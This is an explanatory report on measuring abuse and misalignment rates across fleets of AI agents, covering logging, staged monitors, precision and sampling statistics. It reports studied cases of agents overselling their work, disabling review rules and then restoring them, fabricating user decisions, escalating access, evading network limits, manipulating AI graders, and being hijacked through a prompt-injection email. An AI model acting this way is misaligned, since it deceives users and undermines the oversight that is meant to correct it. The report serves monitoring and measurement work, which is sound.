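# Estimating abuse rates and detecting anomalies across many deployed AI agents

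## What a fleet of agents is and what its logs record

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent opens files, runs programs, reads the results and picks its next step, sometimes for hours and usually with nobody watching. Companies now run so many agents that it makes sense to study them as a population. A fleet is all the agents that one company or operator runs, such as a bank's few hundred customer-service agents or the coding agents that OpenAI runs for millions of users. Anyone responsible for a fleet wants to know how often its agents do harm and in which cases, and they can't learn either by testing a single agent, however carefully.

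Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew quickly in 2026. It had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late August the head of Codex put the figure at 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). There are more agents than users, because many people run several at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point each week, which would be at least half a million of June's users. The tasks can also be long. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 25.6% of a sample of individual users had delegated at least one job that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

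People cannot read all of these logs. A session is one complete run of an agent on one task or conversation. If each of 20 million users starts five sessions a week (an assumed rate), the logs gain 100 million session records a week. At five minutes per record, reading them would take more than 200,000 people working full time.

### One session and its transcript

A programmer at an online shop tells a coding agent that the test for discount codes is failing and asks for a fix. The model can only produce text. A surrounding program, the scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. So the model writes a request to run the tests, and the scaffolding runs them on the programmer's computer and returns the error message as text. The model requests the file that computes prices, finds that the code subtracts the discount twice, writes a corrected line and requests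 the tests again. They pass, and the agent reports that it has finished.

The transcript is the stored record of the messages, each tool call and its result, and, where the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say a full log should also include the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model before every session), any web pages the agent read, and timestamps and identifiers for the user and session. They also want separate logs from the scaffolding, because an agent may leave a bug in place when the scaffolding hasn't passed on all the error messages, and in the model's own log that would look like carelessness.

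An agent's written reasoning is often the most informative part of its log. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the unit tests. But they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a session was innocent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically and in detail, an advantage over human workers. However, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper recommends storage that only the agent's runtime can write to and that either allows additions only or makes tampering evident. Without that protection, logs are most likely to be inaccurate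 for sessions involving a malicious tool or add-on, where accuracy matters most.

### Abuse, misaligned actions and plain failures

Abuse is when a person uses an agent to do something harmful or forbidden, such as writing phishing emails to a particular company's staff. A misaligned action is a harmful or unauthorised action that the agent takes without being asked to. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended system changes and left the machine unusable. "Harmful action" covers both abuse and misaligned actions. A plain failure is bad work, such as when a coding assistant that is meant to add card payments to a website overlooks existing code and plans to write it again.

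The distinction matters because an operator can suspend an abusive customer, but that won't fix a model that oversteps its permissions. The tool call alone often doesn't show which case it is. A command that deletes a customer database looks the same whether a thief ordered it, the agent ran it without being asked, or the owner wanted the old data removed. Telling these cases apart requires the earlier messages, so a log that keeps commands but not prompts is of little help.

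Abuse can come from someone other than the account holder. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This is abuse under the definitions above, since a person directed the harm, but the account holder is the victim. An operator who counted abuse by account and suspended those accounts would suspend the victim.

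### Who can see which logs

Several parties each hold part of the record. The division below is typical, but contracts often change it considerably, especially for the cloud host, a company that rents out access to models on its own machines.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, reasoning and outputs for all the customers it serves directly | Effects on a customer's systems beyond what the tool results contain; traffic that a cloud host handles |
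| Cloud host | Accounts, volume and timing; content if the contract allows it | The same model's traffic elsewhere; actions on machines outside its cloud |
| Business customer | Its own staff's prompts, the tool results, and what changed in its own systems | Other customers' sessions; the model's internal activity; often the full reasoning |
| Tool provider | Calls to its own service, from many agents | The instruction behind a call, and the rest of the session |

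*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a deployer's logs show how a tool affects the agent's behaviour as a whole, while a tool provider's logs show more of the tool's own effects. It also notes that investigators may have to join the logs of different agents when one agent continues another's work.

The model developer can best see patterns across many customers. At least for code, that view is concentrated among a few developers. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of public software projects on GitHub, found that a small number of coding agents account for most of the adoption. But a business customer is better placed to learn that a particular change broke something, because it owns the systems that broke.

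Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. An investigator who learns of a harmful session after six weeks may find the transcript gone, unless it was flagged at the time. Coverage is the share of all agent activity that is logged and reaches a monitor, and any figure about a fleet describes only the covered part.

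### From log to response

A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Most operators who monitor at scale work in stages, because careful reading is expensive and nearly all sessions are harmless. They first log the sessions, then run a cheap automated screen on all of them. A stronger model reads the flagged transcripts closely, perhaps alongside other sessions from the same account. People review what remains, and someone responds by suspending an account, undoing a change, warning those affected or retraining the model.

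OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for the company's internal traffic. It begins with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical activity instead of its text. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents*, the probes inspect that activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. The post questions whether these internal signals add safety beyond simpler checks on behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports on cases from the preceding six months.

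All of this can happen after a session ends or while it runs. After the session, a reviewer has the whole transcript and more time, but cannot prevent the actions the review uncovers. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines the alternative, in which automated systems track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies (departures from the normal pattern), and either halt the agent or hand the decision to a person. The need for real-time detection depends on the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much freedom the agent has. In the shop example, the programmer can reverse a bad edit in seconds, so later review is enough. Payments and emails can't be reversed as easily, so they have to be checked before they are sent.

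Real-time blocking requires computing that Partnership on AI says can rival the cost of running the agents, and it can interrupt customers. A false alarm in later review wastes a reviewer's time, but in a blocking system it stops a customer's legitimate work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. The two also catch different failures. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints set in advance work only against failures that someone predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest.

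### Why most flags are false

Three measures describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Recall and the false-alarm rate each concern one kind of session, so a developer can measure them on a test set of any composition. Precision depends also on how common harm is in the traffic:

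precision = (recall × harmful sessions) ÷ (recall × harmful sessions + false-alarm rate × harmless sessions)

Suppose a fleet runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The monitor catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,089 total flags, only 0.9%, or about one in 112, are real. A person who spent five minutes on each flag would need 21 working weeks to find the 90.

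The monitor's precision is low because harm is rare. On a test set in which half the transcripts are harmful, its precision would be 99%. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 cases at the same false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 1%. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 11,000.

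This is the main argument for a second stage. If a stronger model rereads the 10,089 flagged transcripts, again with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, which raises precision to 45%. It also misses nine more real cases, so recall for the whole pipeline falls to 81%. The calculation assumes that the two models err independently. If both wrongly flag the same odd but harmless transcripts, such as those of security researchers testing their own systems, precision will rise less, possibly much less.

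### Estimating a rate and finding cases

The 10,089 flags amount to 1% of all sessions, but the true share of harmful sessions is 0.01%. Reporting the flag count as the harm rate would overstate it a hundredfold. Reporting only the 81 confirmed cases would understate it by an amount that depends on the monitor's recall, which nobody knows exactly. A monitor picks transcripts because they look suspicious, which is the right way to find cases but makes the flagged transcripts unrepresentative of all sessions.

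Estimating a rate requires a sample that resembles the whole fleet, in practice a random one. But a random sample is nearly useless for finding harmful sessions, because a thousand sessions drawn from the fleet above would include none about 90% of the time.

Even a random sample represents only the pool it comes from. Axios noted that the 25.6% figure for day-long tasks is based on a random 0.1% of individual Codex users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries. That pool is probably good enough for studying how people work, but it would be a poor one for estimating abuse, because people who plan to misuse an agent have an obvious reason not to share their transcripts.

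## What an abuse rate counts

A harm rate is the fraction of examined units, such as all the sessions in a month, that contain a harmful action. An abuse rate is the fraction that contain abuse. The earlier example assumed 100 harmful sessions in a million, but an operator with real logs first has to decide what counts as harmful, how severe it must be, and which unit, period and population to use. Any of these decisions can change the rate tenfold, even if the agents' behavior stays the same.

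An operator must decide whether its abuse rate counts attempts or only completed harm. Suppose a customer asks an agent to write phishing emails and the agent refuses. If the operator counts attempts, the session belongs in the numerator, and the rate measures how often customers try to misuse the agent. Counting only completed harm excludes the session, and the rate then measures how often misuse gets past the safeguards. Both rates are useful, but an operator that switches from the first to the second will report a drop in abuse even if neither customers' behavior nor the safeguards have changed.

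### One fleet, three rates

Suppose that in one month 100,000 accounts run 1,000,000 sessions of 50 actions each. Twenty of those accounts produce a total of 400 abusive sessions, each containing one abusive action.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 400 ÷ 50,000,000 | 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000 | How accurate a check must be if it runs before every action |
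| Session | 400 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 | How many transcripts to sample and how many reviewers to hire |
| Account | 20 ÷ 100,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | Whom to suspend, and whether to check identities at sign-up |

The per-action rate matters most for real-time blocking. A check that wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions would interrupt customers about 50,000 times a month while preventing at most 400 abusive actions. The per-session rate matters for later review, because at that rate a random sample of 2,500 transcripts will contain one abusive session on average.

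The per-account rate shows whether suspensions can work. Here 20 accounts produced all the abuse, so suspending them would end it, at least until the abusers open new ones. If 400 different accounts had each produced one abusive session, the first two rates would be the same, but the per-account rate would be 0.4%, and suspending accounts after a first offence would have prevented none of the abuse.

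Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the abusive actions cluster. If the same 400 abusive actions had occurred in 40 sessions, ten in each, the per-action rate would stay the same, but the per-session rate would drop to 0.004%.

The length of the reporting period affects the per-account rate more than the per-session rate. If the operator suspends the 20 abusers every month and 20 new ones replace them, the per-session rate stays at 0.04% all year, but the share of accounts that were abusive at some point in the year climbs to about 0.24%. A company that publishes an annual per-account rate will look twelve times worse than an identical company that publishes a monthly one.

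The choice of population is the easiest to overlook. If all 400 abusive sessions involved sending email, and only 100,000 of the million sessions had email access, the rate among sessions where this abuse was possible is 0.4%, ten times the overall rate. An operator about to give every agent email access should plan with the higher rate, though doing so assumes that the new users resemble the current ones.

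An incident from 2026 shows how much an abuse rate depends on the unit and the population. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs, or 8%. The investigators catalogued 19 such actions, an average of 16 per 100 runs. This second figure is not a share of runs, since one run can contribute several actions. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because every run was an attempt at the same hacking challenge. The pooled rate also doesn't describe any one model well, because 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

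### Transluce's study of coding agents

The most detailed public measurement of a harm rate in real use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), in which the AI research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 coding sessions. It covers two behaviours. "Overselling" means telling the user that work is more complete, more certain or better verified than the transcript supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. The check can be an automated test, a required human approval or a rule in the project's instructions. This report uses "monitor" in a narrower sense, so "weakening review" is a clearer name for the second behaviour. Both behaviours are misaligned actions, so the study measures a harm rate but not an abuse rate.

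Somewhat more than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes these as sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers opted into a tool that records their coding agents' activity. Such early adopters may not represent all users, according to the paper. The remaining sessions came from Transluce's internal coding work.

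Transluce used a language model, Claude Opus 5, as the judge. It read each transcript with a written rubric for one behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. The researchers built each rubric in three steps:

1. Claude Fable drafted a rubric from a short description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where needed.
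2. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked cases that the judge had called severe, compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the rubric.
3. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent from each session marked severe, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

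The second model reviewed only sessions that the judge had marked severe, so it could catch false alarms but not missed cases. Transluce chose this design because it particularly wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases. The published rates therefore still need to be corrected for the judge's errors, which requires a separate sample of human labels.

A case was severe if it was flagrant or consequential. A flagrant case was blatant and persistent, or showed evidence of malicious intent, such as an agent making a claim it had noted in its reasoning was false. A consequential case had a serious result, such as unreviewed code going live or a destructive change that would be hard to reverse. If severity was unclear from the transcript, the judge had to answer no.

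| Source and behaviour | Sessions judged | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, weakening review | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat, overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own, weakening review | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own, overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severity threshold alone changes the overselling rate on SWE-chat by a factor of 19. A headline could truthfully report that coding agents mislead their users in a third of sessions, or that they seriously mislead them in one session out of 55. One session may contain both behaviours, so adding the two severe rates could count some sessions twice. The share of SWE-chat sessions with at least one severe case is between 1.9% and 3.7%.

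With the same judge and the same rubrics, agents weakened review 21 times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own work. The study doesn't establish why. Many coding sessions have no review rule for an agent to break but still count in the denominator, so projects with more rules will tend to show more violations. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained explicit code review rules, accounted for 41 severe cases of weakened review, almost half of the total. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. They are not evidence that this user's agents were unusually bad, or that other users would be safer without review rules.

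The SWE-chat rates also mostly reflect one model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, and newer models have since replaced it. Overselling ranged from 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, but these figures come from 37 and 46 sessions respectively, and developers give different models different tasks. Transluce calls such comparisons unreliable and says a fair one would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

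It is hard to establish that an agent left out something important because the judge has to check the entire transcript. The researchers decided not to measure behaviours like laziness for similar reasons. They also couldn't always tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered, since they didn't have the full codebase. Unclear cases counted as not severe, so the severe rates for these two behaviours are probably too low, at least in this population.

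### Consent, repair and honest mistakes

One agent in the study repeatedly merged its changes into a project, overriding the protection meant to prevent this, and the user responded by asking it to commit more changes. The user may have been glad to skip the usual process, or may not have noticed. Transluce's rubric requires informed intent, which means the user must name the bypass or approve it after the agent has explained what it is about to skip. A general instruction to get the job done doesn't count. This is a sensible rule, but it makes the rate depend on how explicitly people talk to their agents. If a team tolerates shortcuts without saying so, the judge will find many violations that nobody on the team minds.

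Under the rubric, the judge must assess each session at its worst point, so a case stays in the numerator even if the agent later restores a safeguard or apologises. In one of the rubric's worked examples, an agent switched off the rule that required a review, merged its own change, and immediately switched the rule back on. The setting looked untouched by the end of the session, but the unreviewed code was already running. Assessing the worst point is the right choice for studying how agents behave when a rule is in their way. Someone estimating the cost of damage should instead count what remained broken afterwards, and would get a lower rate from the same transcripts.

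Separating abuse from plain failure is harder still. Under the rubric, the judge can't call it severe when an agent misreads a test result and reports success, because that is a mistake, but inventing a result can count as severe. In another worked example, a faulty tool returned blank answers to sixteen questions meant for the user. The agent made up sixteen decisions, recorded them as the user's own and committed the file. The damage was small because the user noticed and the file was reverted, but the case still counted as severe because it was flagrant. A "severe" rate under this test therefore combines serious consequences with serious misconduct, and publishing the two separately would be useful.

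Whether a session is abuse can depend on consent. A security tester probing an employer's website and an attacker probing a stranger's may type nearly the same requests, and the transcript may contain no proof of who owns the site. An operator can count such sessions as abuse, leave them out, or report them as a separate category. Reporting them separately is usually best because it shows readers how much the total depends on them.

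### Why Anthropic's rates look so much lower

Anthropic published far smaller figures in the system card (a developer's report on a model's testing and behaviour) for Claude Mythos Preview. Most come from automated monitoring of the company's internal use. The lowest is 0.0002%, or one in 500,000.

| Behaviour | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to complete a task | Under 0.01% | Completions |
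| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user likely intended | Under 0.01% | Completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% | Completions |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% | Completions |
| Escalating access when blocked | About 0.2% | Training episodes |
| Getting round network restrictions | About 0.05% attempted, 0.01% succeeded | Training episodes |

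The introduction to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* uses another unit, reporting that earlier versions concealed that they had broken a rule in under 0.001% of "interactions". For attempts to manipulate an AI judge that was grading the model's work, Anthropic gives only a count, fewer than ten. OpenAI has stated rates per 100,000 turns.

Anthropic's 0.01% for Mythos Preview can't be compared directly with Transluce's 1.9%, because the first is a share of completions and the second is a share of sessions. A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent typically produces a new one at every step. *SWE-chat* reports 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. If a session contains 59 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 0.6% of sessions are affected, which is about a third of Transluce's figure rather than 1/190 of it. With 190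 completions per session, the limit rises to 1.9%, the same as Transluce's figure. With 500, which is plausible for jobs that run all day, it rises to 5%. Anthropic's figure is only an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower, but nobody can say which rate is higher without knowing the number of completions per session.

Converting the rates to the same unit would not make them comparable, because the numerators differ too. Getting round a technical restriction only partly overlaps with weakening review, and Anthropic's list has no close match for overselling. Transluce's judge checked every session in its sample for one behaviour at a time, while Anthropic's figures count what a much broader monitoring system found. According to Anthropic's alignment risk update, Claude Opus 4.6 monitors cover most internal users, checking all of some traffic and samples of the rest. A second stage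 removes common false alarms and passes the most concerning actions to researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic's rates therefore exclude anything the monitors missed.

The populations also differ. Anthropic's monitoring covered its own employees using early and final versions of Mythos Preview, while SWE-chat covered outside developers who mostly used Opus 4.6. Even within Anthropic's card, the rates for similar behaviour are at least 20 times apart, with access escalation in 0.2% of training episodes and attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions in internal use. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between training and use, and some certainly comes from counting episodes in one case and completions in the other.

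Upper limits can also hide change. Anthropic later reported that unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the same limit as before. That limit would be the same if the true rate had fallen from 0.009% to 0.001% or risen from 0.001% to 0.009%.

### Counts with no denominator

Many widely quoted figures about misbehaving agents are counts, not rates. For example, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and on deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user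 even on closer review.

The catalogue's total is weak evidence of how often incidents occur because of how the incidents were collected. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 successful cheating attempts. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Ranking developers by these numbers would mainly penalize the one that published the most.

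METR also found that none of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence in the logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is reassuring about the 44 incidents but weak evidence about incidents outside the catalogue, since an incident is much less likely to be catalogued if the agent erased the evidence. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

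*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reports a much larger count. The researchers searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, and collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap model reduced these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of those from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Some involved real losses. In one, a coding agent deleted an entire live system holding two and a half years of student submissions.

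This total also depends on the cutoff score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182. The scoring model agreed with human reviewers slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other, but that test used only 52 posts, far too few to detect an error rate of 0.1%. If the model wrongly accepted that share of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 would be false.

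The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, and negative posts about AI in general only 1.3-fold. These comparisons make it unlikely that people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour. They don't adjust for how much people were using agents, which is the denominator a harm rate needs. The number of incidents in such a count is roughly a product:

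incidents counted = sessions run × harm rate per session × share of harmful sessions that someone posts and the search finds

A 4.9-fold rise could mean 3.5 times as many sessions and a 1.4-fold increase in reporting, with no change in how agents behave. It could also mean that sessions doubled, reporting stayed level and the harm rate rose about 2.5-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in how the models tend to behave as possible causes, and say their method can't separate them. Growth in use is a serious possibility, since Codex's weekly users roughly quadrupled in the summer of 2026, and at a constant harm rate that could alone quadruple the number of Codex incidents.

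Later coverage of the same project shows how easily such counts mislead. In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) both reported that incidents had nearly doubled from June to July. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gave the exact figures as 158 and 306. But the researchers had counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the method changed in between, July was about level with late winter, and the near-doubling reflects a low June count as much as a high July count.

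Different ways of collecting reports give different totals. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the London project counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that such databases draw heavily on news reports, which tend to leave out technical incidents where nobody was badly hurt. Posts on X are instead biased towards programmers who recognise odd behaviour and are free to share it.

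Counts like these are still useful. One well-documented case proves that a behaviour can happen outside a laboratory, however many sessions pass without it. A collection of cases shows what forms the behaviour takes and gives people building monitors examples to test against. A sudden jump in the count is a good reason to investigate, ideally by asking the developers for their own logs, which contain the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

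Surveys that ask firms whether an agent has ever overstepped its permissions use the number of firms as the denominator. Because of the word "ever", the answer depends heavily on how much a firm has used its agents. Suppose every firm's agents overstep in 0.04% of sessions, independently of one another. A firm that has run 100 sessions has a 4% chance of at least one case, and a firm that has run 10,000 has a 98% chance. If the typical firm went from 100 sessions to 10,000 over a year, the share answering yes could rise from 4% to 98% with no change in the agents. This also assumes that each firm would know about any case. A firm that keeps no logs can honestly answer no, so better monitoring will tend to raise the share as well.

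## Estimating a rate from a sample of logs

An operator can't read every session, so it has to estimate the harm rate from a sample. The simplest way is to draw sessions at random, each with the same chance of selection, and have people label each one as harmful or not. If x of the n sampled sessions are harmful, the estimate is x ÷ n. For example, five harmful sessions in a sample of 20,000 give an estimate of 0.025%.

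Another draw of 20,000 might contain three harmful sessions, or eight. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for an estimated rate p is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The formula works badly when the sample contains only a few harmful sessions. For one harmful session in 10,000, it gives 0.01% ± 0.02%, so the lower end is below zero. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.00025% to 0.056%, so a single case leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

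For rare harms, the precision of an estimated rate depends almost entirely on x, the number of harmful sessions in the sample. The relative margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √x, so 100 harmful sessions give a margin of about 20%.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 80,000 sessions contains eight harmful ones on average, and the estimate is between half and twice the true rate about 95% of the time. With 40,000 sessions, that falls to 89%. At five minutes per session, one reviewer would need more than three years to review 80,000 sessions. An estimate within 10% of the true rate would need about 3.8 million sessions. These figures assume that sessions are independent. A sample with no harmful sessions needs other methods.

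### Correcting the share that a monitor flags

A monitor can read every session, but the share it flags differs from the harm rate. In the first fleet described above, false alarms made the flagged share a hundred times too high. An operator that knows the monitor's recall and specificity can estimate the true rate from the flagged share.

The monitor flags a share of the harmful sessions equal to its recall, and a share of the harmless ones equal to one minus its specificity. Together they make up the flagged share:

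flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It assumes that the monitor does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the monitor flagged harmful and harmless sessions at the same rate, the denominator would be zero.

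Suppose a monitor flags 1.2% of sessions and has 80% recall and 99% specificity, which means a 1% false-positive rate. The numerator is 1.2% − 1% = 0.2% and the denominator is 80% − 1% = 79%, so the corrected rate is about 0.25%. About five-sixths of the flags are false alarms. The table shows how the corrected rate changes if the operator's estimate of the monitor's accuracy is slightly wrong.

| Recall | Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
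|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.2% | 0.51% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 0% |
| 80% | 98.7% | −0.13%, which is impossible |
| 60% | 99.0% | 0.34% |

Cutting recall by 20 percentage points raises the estimate by about a third. Changing specificity by 0.2 points either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the share of content it flags is 90% higher than the true share. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, subject to a minimum recall.

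For a rare harm, the estimate depends on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure accurately enough. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 harmless sessions and find that the monitor flagged ten of them. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected harm rate could be anything from zero to 0.9%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 152,000 labelled sessions, and the corrected harm rate would still have a margin of error of about 25%. If those sessions were a random sample, they would include about 380 harmful ones, and the operator could get a margin of about 10% by counting them directly, without using the monitor.

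*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when an AI judge, corrected for its errors, gives a better estimate than human labels alone. It compares using a fixed number of human labels to estimate the rate directly with using them to measure the errors of a judge that then labels unlimited data. A judge that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless sessions helps only if the true rate is above about 1%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time helps only above about 0.1%. As a rough guide, the correction is worth using when harm is more common than false alarms, which is rarely the case for serious harm.

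Their experiments were on an easier problem, estimating how often people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on such pairs, none of the seven judges they tested gave estimates with lower variance than human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini achieved lower variance.

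Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased even when harmful cases are more common in the labelled set than in real traffic, provided that recall and specificity are the same in both. An operator can therefore measure recall on a collection of known attacks instead of waiting for real ones. However, equal recall is a strong assumption. If staged attacks are easier to spot than real ones, the operator will overestimate recall and underestimate harm.

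### Sampling by monitor score

A monitor is usually more useful for deciding which sessions people should read. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the sessions into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and scales each result up to the size of its group. Suppose the operator splits a million sessions by the monitor's suspicion score:

| Monitor score | Sessions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful sessions | 95% interval |
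|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,660 to 2,380 |
| Low | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | 13 to 2,760 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 101 | 2,495 | 1,900 to 4,800 |

The estimated harm rate is about 0.25%, with an interval of roughly 0.19% to 0.48%. The calculation doesn't use the monitor's recall or specificity. Poor monitor scores widen the interval but don't bias the estimate, because people supplied every label and the logs were sampled at random within each stratum.

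Most of the uncertainty comes from the single harmful session with a low score, which accounts for a fifth of the estimated total but about 88% of the variance. The estimate would have been 2,000 if reviewers had found no such sessions and 2,990 if they had found two. Moving reviews from one group to the other would barely help, because the current split is already close to the best one for 2,500 reviews. To reduce the uncertainty, the operator needs either more reviews of low-score sessions or a monitor that gives low scores to fewer harmful sessions.

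Stratification is still well worth doing. A simple random sample of 2,500 sessions would contain about six harmful ones, and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be nearly twice that of the stratified sample. Reducing the error to the stratified level would take about 9,000 reviews.

The gain from stratifying depends on how much of the harm is in the highest-scoring sessions. In the example above, the top 1% of sessions contain 80% of the estimated harm. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, works through a less favourable case modelled on YouTube, where the riskiest 1% of video views contain only a quarter of the violations. With 4,000 reviews and five strata, the standard error is 0.054 percentage points, against 0.071 for a simple random sample. A simple random sample would need 1.7 times as many reviews to match the stratified one,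 compared with 3.6 times in the example above. More than half of the reviews still go to the lowest-risk stratum. Using nine strata lowers the error only to 0.052 points.

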